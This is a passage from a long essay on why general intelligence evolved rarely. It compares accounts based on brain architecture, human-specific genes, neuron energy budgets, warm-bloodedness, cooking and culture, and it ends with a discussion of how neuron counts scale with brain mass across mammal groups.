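The earliest step produced the nerve net, which jellyfish and hydras still have. It has no brain, and its neurons coordinate locally. A nerve net can carry signals across a large body much faster than chemicals can diffuse through it. Once animals had nerve nets, parts of the net could specialise. A hydra, for example, has three separate networks, which make its body narrower, shorter or longer. Simple forms of learning could also evolve, such as no longer reacting to a harmless stimulus.

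Centralisation gave animals such as flatworms a brain in the head, close to the main sense organs. Connecting every part of the body to a hub takes fewer fibres than connecting every part to every other part. Information flows mostly from the senses through the brain to the muscles. With a central coordinator, animals could evolve limbs and other specialised body parts. They could also combine their senses, and so learn about something through one sense and recognise it through another.

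Insect brains are recurrent, meaning they feed results back into earlier stages of processing. Reusing the same neurons takes more time than adding more layers, but it saves space and energy. Because activity can circulate after a stimulus ends, recurrent brains made working memory possible, and with it the ability to connect events separated in time. An insect can also cancel out changes in its view caused by its own movements, and predict some consequences of its actions.

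Vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses) have several recurrent systems that run in parallel and influence one another. Barron and colleagues call this arrangement laminated, but the term doesn't refer to the neocortex's physical layers, and they think the clustered pallium of birds is probably equivalent. When a mammal learns a skill, loops between the cortex and basal ganglia select a goal while loops between the cortex and cerebellum refine the movements. With practice, the cerebellum takes over some of the control. Several pathways often contribute to one task, so one can take on a new function without the animal losing the old one. This made new abilities easier to evolve, including predicting in detail what the animal itself or another animal will do.

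The last transition, which Barron and colleagues attribute to humans, is to reflection. In computing, a reflective program can read and modify its own code. A reflective brain can represent and rearrange the steps it uses to handle a task. This let humans use symbolic language efficiently, since a sentence can act as an instruction that changes how another person works through a problem. Groups could then divide up tasks too complex for any one member. Barron and colleagues do not decide whether reflection required language or language required reflection.

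Their account supports the general idea that some designs must precede others, since recurrence is powerful only in a brain that is already centralised. But it gives mammals no special place, because the neocortex is not one of the five transitions and mammals share the laminated architecture with fish, reptiles and birds. Octopuses must have evolved it separately.

The order of the transitions is not a ranking. In *All animal intelligence was shaped by just five leaps in brain evolution* (2023), Barron points out that a bee can learn to navigate for kilometres around its hive with less than 20 minutes of flight, while a human can't walk for the first year.

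Reflection is the least convincing of the five transitions. Barron and colleagues want to define transitions by structure, because a list of impressive abilities would be biased towards humans. Yet they define reflection mostly by what it allows a brain to do, and they associate it with frontal regions that other primates also have. They present their evolutionary explanations as possible accounts of how the changes happened. They explain how nerve nets, centralisation and recurrence could have saved resources, but offer no comparable explanation for reflection.

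### A large set of tools

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that general intelligence may have no central design. A brain could be general because it has a very large set of mental tools, many ways to connect them, and some simple methods of searching for useful combinations. Each tool might be intricate, but the whole set would have little overall structure.

Hanson takes the chemistry of single-celled organisms as his model. Organisms that can live in many environments make far more kinds of enzyme than they need in any one. The surplus uses energy but makes adaptation easier. He illustrates this with a toy problem in which random changes alter a circuit that connects four inputs to four outputs. With only four logic gates, evolution has too few alternative circuits to find new functions easily. When the circuit has sixteen gates, many versions do the same job, and evolution can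 move among them until it reaches one that is close to a circuit with a new function.

In a brain, the search for combinations would happen on three timescales. Evolution would select some connections, individuals would strengthen or prune others as they learned, and culture would spread the combinations that worked. Hanson thinks this fits the facts that practised tasks activate less of the brain and that people often recover abilities after brain damage by using the parts that remain.

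Hanson's proposal falls between Cannell's view and Ruthenis's. The tools are part of the brain's inherited design, but their number is closer to a matter of scale. Ability should mostly grow gradually as tools accumulate, with a jump only when an animal has enough of them for some especially important job. Hanson suspects that for early humans this job was copying one another reliably. Reliable copying would have changed how fast human abilities grew more than it changed the abilities themselves, without much change in brain structure.

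The neurophysiologist William Calvin made a related point about behaviour in Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. He argued that omnivores have a larger repertoire of basic moves because their ancestors had to change foods so often. Mountain gorillas eat 50 pounds of leaves a day, while chimpanzees switch between fruit, termites, leaves and meat. The weakness of Hanson's idea is that nobody has a list of the tools, so it is hard to check whether a chimpanzee has fewer than a human.

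### Was the human brain redesigned?

The necessary design might also have appeared very late, after the human and chimpanzee lines split. The most direct evidence comes from genes that only humans have. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reviews several that arose when a stretch of DNA was accidentally copied and the copy took on a role of its own.

Three of them belong to a family called *NOTCH2NL*. Other apes have a single version, which doesn't work. The human versions cause neuron-producing cells to multiply. When researchers disabled two of them in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, the neuron-producing cells turned into neurons too early. Another human gene, *ARHGAP11B*, produced folds in the normally smooth cortex of mice. In marmosets, small monkeys, it slightly enlarged the brain and added a fold. *SRGAP2C*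 affects neurons after they have formed. In mice, it slows their maturation and gives them more of the spines on which synapses form.

These experiments show that the genes can change a brain, but not that they produced the human one. Researchers usually make an animal produce far more of the protein than evolution would have added. The effect of *ARHGAP11B* also doesn't match human anatomy well, since in marmosets it added neurons only to the upper layers of the cortex, which are no thicker in humans than in other apes. Lancaster also looked up the genes in a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people. Nobody lacked both copies of *NOTCH2NLA*, which suggests that it is essential. But several people had no working copy of *ARHGAP11B*, and others had none of *SRGAP2C* or of the other two *NOTCH2NL* genes. Similar genes may compensate for the missing ones, but none of these four genes can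 be indispensable by itself to a normal human brain.

All of these genes affect how many neurons or synapses form, or how quickly they mature. Some researchers, including Calvin and the anthropologist Dean Falk, have argued that the human brain was reorganised as well as enlarged. Calvin proposed that people reused circuits for planning fast movements, such as throwing, when they developed language. Falk studies endocasts, which record the outline of a brain and some of its folds, but a groove in a new position may only mean that the area beside it grew. Lancaster notes that other primates also have the main language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, and appear to use them in communication. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal parts of the language system, is a better candidate for new wiring because it reaches much further into the temporal lobe in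 humans than in chimpanzees.

The visual cortex shows clearer evidence of restructuring, but the change happened long before humans existed. According to Lancaster, the primary visual cortex is about 2.5 times as thick in primates as in mice, and its upper layers are more than four times as thick. Neurons in those layers mainly send signals to other parts of the cortex, so primates have proportionately more of the tissue that connects cortical regions. Macaques also have cell types in the fourth layer that rodents lack. A mouse brain is therefore not quite the miniature human brain that Cannell described, although it has the same major parts.

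A LessWrong commenter raised a different objection to Cannell's claim that scale is what matters, citing mice that had received human cells. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) put human cells that give rise to glia into the forebrains of newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. Glia are brain cells that support neurons and influence their synapses. According to the review *Human astrocytes*, the transplanted cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus. Many became astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia, and kept the large size and complex form typical of human ones.

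Han and colleagues found that synapses in these mice strengthened much more after intense activity. The mice also learned better in all four tests: escaping a maze, remembering an object's location, and learning to fear a particular place and a particular tone. Mice that received mouse glia instead showed no improvement, so the operation itself was not the cause. Spitzer (2013) describes a likely mechanism, in which the human astrocytes release a signalling molecule that leads neurons to put more receptors at their synapses.

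Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted the result. He suggested that the human cells might use more energy, in which case the faster learning might not be worth the extra energy for a wild mouse. The experiment shows that better components can improve learning without adding neurons. It can't show that humans needed a redesign after they split from chimpanzees, because the researchers didn't compare human glia with chimpanzee glia. Lancaster reports that humans share much of their astrocyte diversity with other primates, although some types seem to be larger and more numerous in humans.

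Better maze scores are also a doubtful sign of a better brain. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022), the human glia that improved learning carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people. Results from such transplants need careful interpretation, according to the paper.

The strongest evidence against a human redesign comes from comparisons with the other great apes. Lancaster reports that the layers of the cortex are unchanged in humans, and that the proportions of cell types within them do not differ among great apes. A broad survey of cells found every type of human neuron in at least one other primate. Humans do have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, a difference of roughly 8 billion.

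Organoids suggest how the human cortex could expand without a new design. In human tissue, the founding cells of the cortex take longer to switch from multiplying quickly to producing neurons than in chimpanzee or gorilla tissue. This delay creates a larger founding population, which produces more of the later cells, and the cortex gains columns side by side without becoming thicker. Most of the known changes in the human line therefore add units of an old kind. If evolution did need a special design, most of that design probably existed before the great apes diverged.

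However, Lancaster cites evidence that individual neurons in the human cortex have longer and more branched input fibres than those of chimpanzees, with four times as many spines. Together with the additional neurons, this gives the human cortex about 14 trillion more synapses. Measured by synapse count, the difference is one of scale, but a neuron that combines many more inputs may also be able to perform different computations.

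## The view that energy, way of life and culture were what was missing

Brains could stay small in almost every lineage even if a good brain design were common and easy to enlarge. Each added neuron uses energy, and the animal has to make up for it by getting more food, staying safer or having more offspring. If that is the main obstacle, high intelligence is rare because few animals could get enough energy to support many more neurons, and even fewer had much use for them. Biologists who study the energy use of brains have worked out the part about energy supply. The part about usefulness comes mostly from people who study culture, and Cannell relied on it to explain why only humans have advanced technology.

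### The energy budget of a neuron

The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided published rates of brain glucose use by the number of neurons her group had counted in six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 and did not rise or fall with brain size. A brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so the 86 billion neurons of a human brain need about 516 kilocalories. The number of neurons is therefore enough to explain why the human brain uses a fifth of the body's energy.

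The extra energy needed for more neurons can be dangerous in a bad season. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan has about 30 billion neurons, which need 180 kilocalories a day. When fruit is scarce, female orangutans take in 1,800 kilocalories a day at best and lose weight. Doubling their neurons would add 180 kilocalories a day to needs they already can't meet.

A neuron in the cortex uses roughly 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, so a single average per neuron works only if the ratio of neurons in the two regions stays fairly constant across species, as it does in most of the mammals she had counted. The sample is also small, with six species from two groups of mammals, and at least one bird doesn't fit the pattern.

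Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals* describes how Kaya von Eugen and colleagues injected 10 pigeons with a radioactive substance resembling glucose and tracked it through their brains with a scanner. They combined the results with earlier counts of neurons per gram and found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much energy as the average mammalian one. Von Eugen doubts that the small size of bird neurons fully explains the difference. She suggests that the layout of the bird brain may make signalling easier, or that birds' warmer bodies let their neurons work faster.

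If the result holds for other birds, the energy a neuron needs varies between animals. Mammals may be short of energy partly because they inherited neurons that use a lot of it. In that case, the explanations based on energy and design partly overlap.

### Warm bodies and well-fed young

Endothermy is the ability to keep the whole body warm with heat the animal produces itself. It arose separately in mammals and in dinosaurs, the group that includes birds. *Thought for food* (Osvath, Němec and colleagues, 2024) reports that endothermy came with a 20-fold increase in neurons and with new brain structures that support similar functions in the two lineages. The paper's endothermic brain hypothesis is that these brains changed mainly to make foraging more efficient, because a warm body needs much more food.

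Zitan Song and colleagues (2025) treat warmth as a condition for having a large brain rather than a reason to have one. Brains work less well when their temperature is low or varies, so a large brain is more likely to be worth the energy it needs if the body stays warm. The team compared 2,600 vertebrate species. Neuroscience News' *Why Warm-Blooded Animals Evolved the Biggest Brains* reports that higher body temperature went with larger brains in every class of vertebrates, though the relationship was not statistically significant in some. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025), goes further and calls a constantly high body temperature a prerequisite for larger brains. A correlation across living species can't establish that. The announcement also suggests that warmth first evolved for other reasons, such as letting mammals stay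 active at night.

Song and colleagues also found that newborn size and adult brain size had evolved together in birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes such as sharks, but not in other fishes, amphibians or reptiles. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives a likely reason. A young animal has to build and feed its brain before the brain is much good at finding food, and this gap grows with brain size. Parents can cover it with large eggs, pregnancy, milk, food or warmth. As this explanation predicts, mammals' brains have usually finished growing by weaning.

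Mammals and birds, the two warm-blooded lineages, both acquired far more neurons, which suggests that evolution could produce a more capable brain fairly easily once a lineage could supply enough energy to run it. But the structure of the brain also changed in both lineages, so the comparison can't show that only energy had been missing. Shrews are warm-blooded too, so warm blood is far from sufficient for general intelligence.

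### Cooking and the length of the day

Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking may have freed human ancestors from the limit that orangutans face. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had already argued that cooking was important in human evolution because it makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy. In 2012 Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated how long apes and human ancestors would have to spend feeding without cooking.

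The energy a body uses at rest grows roughly as its mass to the power 0.75. The calculation assumed that the calories an animal gathers in an hour of feeding grow only as mass to the power 0.526, so the hours it must feed grow as mass to the power 0.224 (0.75 minus 0.526). An ape twice as heavy needs about 17 per cent more feeding time even without extra neurons, and each additional billion neurons adds 6 kilocalories to its daily needs. An ape that already eats for most of the day can have a very large body or a very large number of neurons, but not both. *First Bites* puts feeding time at 12 hours a day for humans on a raw diet like that of other primates, compared with the one hour that people actually need.

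The assumption about hourly intake is the weak point. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that it is based on 10 primate species that eat mostly plants and fruit, and that it ignores any shift by early humans towards meat and fat. The paper replaces it with a simpler model, in which daily energy is the number of hours spent foraging multiplied by the calories gained per hour, whatever the animal's size. Someone who needs 2,500 kilocalories a day has to forage for 10 hours at 250 an hour but only 5 hours at 500. Better foraging could then have supplied the extra energy that Herculano-Houzel attributes to fire. National Geographic likewise noted that the 2012 calculation could not distinguish between the effects of cooking and those of a diet richer in animal food, and that Wrangham, who favours the cooking explanation, wanted measurements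 of how quickly primates digest raw meat.

Both sides agree that human ancestors had to get more energy from each hour of feeding. However, fire, hunting and skilled foraging all require a fairly capable animal, so they can explain how a brain that was already large got the energy to grow further, but not how the process began.

### Animals that might not profit from a larger brain

Energy can't be the main limit for every animal. By the usual rule for resting metabolism, a 100-tonne blue whale needs about 390,000 kilocalories a day. At 6 kilocalories per billion neurons, an extra trillion, more than ten times the number in a human brain, would add 6,000 kilocalories, or 1.5 per cent. No known whale has close to that many neurons. Whales may have little use for more neurons, or some other limit may apply, such as the time signals take to cross a very large brain.

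Elsewhere, energy constraints do explain some of the variation in brain size. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed many comparisons between species. Mammals that eat fruit or other animals have larger brains for their size than those that eat grass or leaves. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains than their relatives that stay active all year. Reliable care from fathers is also associated with larger brains, while help from other group members is not.

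There is less support for the popular idea that a lineage might free up energy for a larger brain by shrinking its gut, which also uses a lot of energy. Cannell suggested that something like this happened in humans. Heldstab and colleagues report evidence for such a trade-off in some fish, frogs and toads, but little or none in birds and mammals.

Flight is the most obvious demand on a crow's energy. Birds with heavier flight muscles tend to have smaller brains, and so do migratory species, especially those that travel furthest. These comparisons support the idea that flight competes with the brain for energy, but they don't show that a crow would become much more intelligent if it could stop flying.

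Cannell thought that whales and dolphins lack technology because they have no hands and their surroundings offer little to work with. This is plausible, since nobody can light a fire under water, but it is untested, and hard to test because every species in the group has flippers. Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz have tested the influence of social life. According to a letter in the online review Inference (2021), they found the largest brains and the widest range of complex behaviour in whales and dolphins that live in close-knit groups.

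Elephants are the hardest case for an explanation based on way of life, because they have trunks that can handle objects, long lives, long childhoods and stable families, but no language. Cannell explained this by scale instead, saying that an elephant's cortex has about the capacity of a great ape's despite the much larger brain.

Octopuses have eight dexterous arms but little opportunity to learn from one another. Many cephalopods live alone for a year or two and die soon after breeding, and cannibalism is common. The 2021 letter in Inference explains why such animals might depend on what each discovers for itself, but nobody had tested that explanation at the time.

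### Culture as a supply of data

The letter presents this account of octopuses as part of the cultural brain hypothesis, which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues developed as a mathematical model and a computer simulation. They assumed that a larger brain stores and manages more information but uses more energy, and that more information helps an animal survive. Under these assumptions, brains grow until extra knowledge no longer brings in enough energy to cover the extra energy they use.

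Inborn behaviour suits stable surroundings and individual learning suits changeable ones, as Branwen and Zador also argue. The cultural brain hypothesis adds an intermediate case, in which surroundings change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for young animals to benefit from copying their elders. In a narrow range of conditions, the model produces a runaway process in which more knowledge supports larger brains and larger groups, which produce and preserve more knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute human brain growth to this process.

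In social species, the hypothesis predicts that larger brains go with larger groups, more learning from others and a longer youth. Data from primates fit this well, but large brains also take a long time to grow, so a long youth would accompany them even if culture were unimportant. The hypothesis makes a more distinctive prediction for solitary species, which should have large brains and a short youth. Among African mole rats, solitary species have larger brains than those that live in colonies, as predicted, but according to the letter, there was no known comparison of how long their young take to mature.

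Alex Zhu argued in a LessWrong essay that language changed human abilities abruptly, by letting individuals form thoughts of any complexity and groups keep what their members had learned. Apart from language, he saw little in humans that greater brain size could not explain. He also doubted that language required much new brain machinery. Washoe, a chimpanzee, and Alex, a parrot, learned simple forms of symbolic communication that their ancestors had never evolved to use.

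Zhu offered several reasons why other species might still lack language. Language may be useful only to an animal that is already very intelligent. It may also require unusual trust, since words take almost no effort to produce and speakers can easily deceive listeners. He gave no evidence that either was the obstacle.

Cannell described the same change in terms of data. An animal without language learns from roughly one lifetime of experience, while humans with language can draw on up to *N* × *T* lifetimes, from *N* people over *T* generations. A band of 100 people that preserved its knowledge for 50 generations would have up to 5,000 lifetimes of experience, although each member could hold only a compressed part of it. In Cannell's view, the transition needed no new architecture, and culture caused much of the growth of the human brain by making extra neurons worth the energy they used.

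*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to a similar argument, objects that animals have many ways of passing on more than their genes. Beavers, for example, leave dams to later generations, and termites leave mounds. Such inheritance is useful and has evolved many times, so its existence alone can't be what was new in humans. Cannell's argument needs only a large increase in the amount passed on, and a language can carry far more than a dam. But that increase still needs an explanation, and a change in the brain is one candidate.

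### Children and apes on the same tests

If access to culture distinguishes humans, young children should surpass apes in learning from others before they surpass them in other ways. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution.

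The children were about two and a half years old and the chimpanzees about ten on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised set of social skills rather than simply more general intelligence. In their view, these skills appear early and give a child access to its group's knowledge.

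The result supports the view that culture was important, but it counts against the idea that culture needed no change in the brain, because evolution would have had to produce a specialised set of inherited social skills. However, the children had already spent more than two years in human society, and humans tested all the animals, so some of the difference may be due to experience.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as the apes had. Yet by Herculano-Houzel's figures, an orangutan has almost five times as many neurons as a macaque. Either that difference matters little for these tasks, or the tasks are too coarse to detect its effect. If they are too coarse, the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak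 evidence that their general intelligence is similar.

Apes raised among people provide a more direct test of Cannell's claim about data. Washoe, a chimpanzee, and Kanzi, a bonobo, had years of contact with human language and learned to use some of it, but nowhere near as well as a young child. Human data is therefore not enough for an ape's brain to learn language as well as a child does. Cannell can attribute this to apes having fewer neurons, but it also fits the view that language needs new wiring, whose supporters can point to the longer arcuate fasciculus in humans.

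Cannell also wrote that a human raised by animals would be just "a smart animal". The few known cases of children who grew up without human company are poor evidence, because most of these children had also suffered severe neglect. If he is right, though, general intelligence needs both a human brain and culture, so neither was the only missing ingredient.

### Modern brains without civilisation

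Some human skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains within the modern size range, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Zhu and Cannell would expect such a delay if knowledge had to accumulate slowly before people could use it to transform their way of life.

The origins of farming support this view. People developed farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, and some of these populations had been separated for tens of thousands of years. A recent mutation in one region could not have reached them all in time, so the necessary ability must have been much older. The later change was probably in knowledge, population or climate.

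Tasmania may show that the process can also reverse. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age, and a commenter on Zhu's essay wrote that its small population then lost many tools that mainlanders kept. Archaeologists dispute how much the Tasmanians lost and why. If the commenter was right, the same kind of brain can support more or less technology depending on how many people exchange ideas.

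The earlier part of the delay is less clear. Human skulls became rounder over much of the last 300,000 years without a large increase in volume, so the brain may have changed in ways other than size. Zhu himself started his count when behaviourally modern people appeared, about 50,000 years before farming. A late change in the brain that improved language could explain why modern behaviour took so long to appear, and culture could still explain everything that followed.

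### Where the three views part

- Is a neocortex required? Cannell thinks that other kinds of brain can do the same work, and the separate growth of bird and mammal brains fits that idea. Someone who puts design first can accept a bird's pallium as an equivalent, but must then say which shared feature made the difference.
- Does the number of neurons explain intelligence? Cannell expects the capacity of the upper brain regions to be the best predictor. If design matters more, equal numbers can give very unequal abilities. If energy and culture matter more, the number mainly reflects what an animal could afford, and its abilities also depend on what it could learn from others.
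- Is better scaling itself a design? For primates, Patel's character says yes and Cannell calls it a matter of settings. The low energy use of pigeon neurons raises the same problem, since better components can also make growth affordable.
- How much can one history show? In the one lineage that reached the human level, brain plan, neuron count, diet, hands and social life all contributed to the same outcome.
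- What does AI prove? Cannell regards the success of large artificial networks as the best confirmation of his theory, while Ruthenis thought that the models of 2023 revealed little. Zhu cited an early language model as evidence that simple learning methods can acquire much of human language, but such models learn from text that human culture had already accumulated.

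## How neuron numbers grow with brain size in different animals

All three views depend on how many neurons a brain of a given size contains. Direct counts show that some groups of mammals gain far more neurons than others from the same growth in brain weight, so "raw scaling" would have added fewer neurons to a rodent's brain than to a monkey's. For most of the twentieth century, biologists wrongly assumed that all mammals followed a single rule, which would mean that a cow and a chimpanzee have about the same number of neurons, since both their brains weigh about 400 grams.

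### Counting nuclei in dissolved brains

Researchers used to count neurons in thin slices of brain under a microscope, which took so long that they had figures for few whole brains. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method, the isotropic fractionator. A researcher hardens the brain with formaldehyde, cuts it into its main parts and grinds each part in detergent. The detergent breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei, which hold the DNA, intact. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through a known volume of liquid. The researcher then adds a dye that makes DNA glow, counts the nuclei in a few small samples and scales the count up to the whole volume. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei and other cells lack.

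Suppose that 40 millilitres of liquid made from a brain contain 8 million nuclei per millilitre. The brain had 320 million cells, and if five in every eight nuclei carry NeuN, 200 million of them were neurons. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* reports that Herculano-Houzel found about that many neurons in a rat.

*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* notes that the count is accurate only if every nucleus ends up in the liquid and every cell has exactly one nucleus. Some neurons also lack NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these neurons as too few to affect the totals. Repeated samples from the same tissue usually vary by 10 per cent or less, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* (Neves, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014). The method also agrees well with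 older ones, according to *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, which compared it with two others on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee.

The small number of animals is a more serious weakness. Neves and colleagues studied one or two individuals from each of five species. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) covered one animal from each of five hoofed species, including a giraffe that was not fully grown. Both teams counted the cells in one half of each brain and doubled the result.

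The famous figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain is an average from only four men, as Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025) defends the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death.

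A 20% error in neuron counts hardly matters for comparing species whose counts differ a thousandfold, but it matters more for deciding whether humans fit the rule for other primates.

### The exponent and what it implies

The neuronal scaling rule for a group of animals is a power law:

*M* = *c* × *N*ᵃ

*M* is the brain's mass and *N* is its number of neurons. Researchers fit the constants *c* and *a* to the counts for that group. If *a* is 1, a brain with twice as many neurons is twice as heavy. If *a* is greater than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons.

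Dividing both sides by *N* gives the average mass of brain tissue per neuron, *c* × *N*ᵃ⁻¹. With an exponent of 1.5, this mass grows as the square root of *N*, so a brain with 100 times as many neurons has 10 times as much tissue per neuron and a tenth as many neurons per gram. With an exponent of 1, both quantities stay the same at every brain size.

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, infer the average size of neurons from their density. Because the density of other brain cells hardly varies between species, they reason that neurons must be larger on average where they are sparser. Density doesn't show which part of the neuron is larger, so a low density could mean larger cell bodies, longer fibres or more branches.

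Neves and colleagues give the exponents below, and the other two columns follow from them. Afrotherians are a group of mostly African mammals that includes elephants, hyraxes and elephant shrews. Insectivores here are shrews, moles and their relatives.

| Group | Exponent *a* | Brain mass if neurons increase tenfold | Neurons if brain mass increases tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits | 1.50 ± 0.11 | 32 times | 4.6 times |
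| Afrotherians | 1.45 ± 0.16 | 28 times | 4.9 times |
| Primates and tree shrews | 1.13 ± 0.04 | 13 times | 7.7 times |
| Insectivores | 1.02 ± 0.11 | 10 times | 9.6 times |

The exact exponents depend on which species researchers include. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gave 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for non-human primates. She calls primate scaling linear, which is a fair approximation, but with an exponent of 1.13, the tissue per neuron still grows by about a third with each tenfold increase in neurons.

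The difference between the exponents matters more as brains grow. If a mammal with a 10-gram brain and 1 billion neurons has descendants with 100-gram brains, they will have 10 billion neurons with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 1.5, they will have 4.6 billion, because the number grows by a factor of 10 to the power 1/1.5, or 4.6. After another tenfold growth, to 1 kilogram, the totals are 100 billion and about 22 billion. The effect is visible in living animals. A capybara, the largest rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain.

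The capybara can also be used to estimate the weight of a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 54 times the capybara's 1.6 billion. If brain weight grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.5, the rodent brain would weigh roughly 400 times the capybara's 75 grams, or 30 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's published figure is 35 kilograms, higher mainly because she uses an exponent of 1.55, which gives 36 kilograms by the same method. The estimate extends the rule far beyond any real rodent, and the stated error in the exponent alone gives a range of about 19 to 45 kilograms. The heaviest known brain, a whale's, weighs about 9 kilograms, roughly half the low end of that range.

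Individual species can differ greatly from their group's rule. A brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, some 250 million. Herculano-Houzel told Science News Explores, in *Dog wins tally of nerve cells*, that the bear has 80 per cent fewer neurons than she would expect. She suspects that large predators can't catch enough food to support more.

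The African elephant is an even more striking exception. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel calculated that an elephant would have 23 billion neurons if its brain followed the rodent rule and 241 billion if it followed the primate rule. She thought the lower figure more likely, and therefore expected humans to have more neurons than any other animal. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion, three times the human number, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum. That left about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex. The elephant's total is close to the primate prediction even though its cortex is much more like that of a giant rodent. A single exponent for the whole brain can hide such differences between its parts.

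### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's best-known claim is that the human brain has as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms, the rule she derived from other primates predicts 93 billion neurons, and counts from four men's brains averaged 86 billion. The rodent rule predicts only 12 billion. In her view, humans have so many neurons because they are primates and have the largest brains of any primate.

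She also argues that the human cortex is less unusual than it looks. It makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but holds only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals.

If this is right, evolution didn't need a new way of building brains when the human line split from that of chimpanzees. That fits Lancaster's evidence that most of the known changes in the human line added more units of a kind that already existed. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) uses the primate rule to estimate neuron numbers for extinct relatives of humans from their skull volumes. The estimates rise from 27–35 billion in australopithecines, early upright-walking relatives of humans, to 62 billion in *Homo erectus* and 76–90 billion in Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Because these estimates are calculated using the rule, they can't serve as evidence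 for it.

The match is weaker in the cortex, which matters most to the argument. The primate rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human size, but the count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, but the shortfall is more than a third. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, all below the prediction. The rule also predicts too many neurons for the five women in Lent's later study. It gives about 81 billion for brains of their weight, a fifth more than the 67 billion that his group counted. None of this suggests that humans have unusually many neurons, but the rule is a rougher guide to the human brain than the comparison of 93 with 86 billion makes it seem.

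The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack neurons more densely than other mammals, but told SAPIENS he was not yet convinced that they also add neurons faster as their brains grow. If primates had more neurons per gram at every brain size but the same scaling exponent as rodents, their advantage would be a fixed multiple at all sizes. Barton pointed out that Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of several hundred primate species. Her 2009 analysis also did not account for how closely those species are related, which matters because species that inherited similar brains from a common ancestor are not independent evidence for a scaling rule.

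Another objection is that the human brain could have a normal number of cells but an abnormal arrangement of them. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex but only 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Those figures go back to the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, and Herculano-Houzel cites modern measurements that contradict the idea of an enlarged human prefrontal cortex. Her claim is about the number of cells, and she agrees that the sizes of particular regions and the connections between them may also contribute to human abilities.

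### Four shifts in 300 million years

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, used far more species and accounted for how those species are related. They counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 species of birds. Adding published counts brought the total to 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles. Until then, researchers had counts for only four reptiles.

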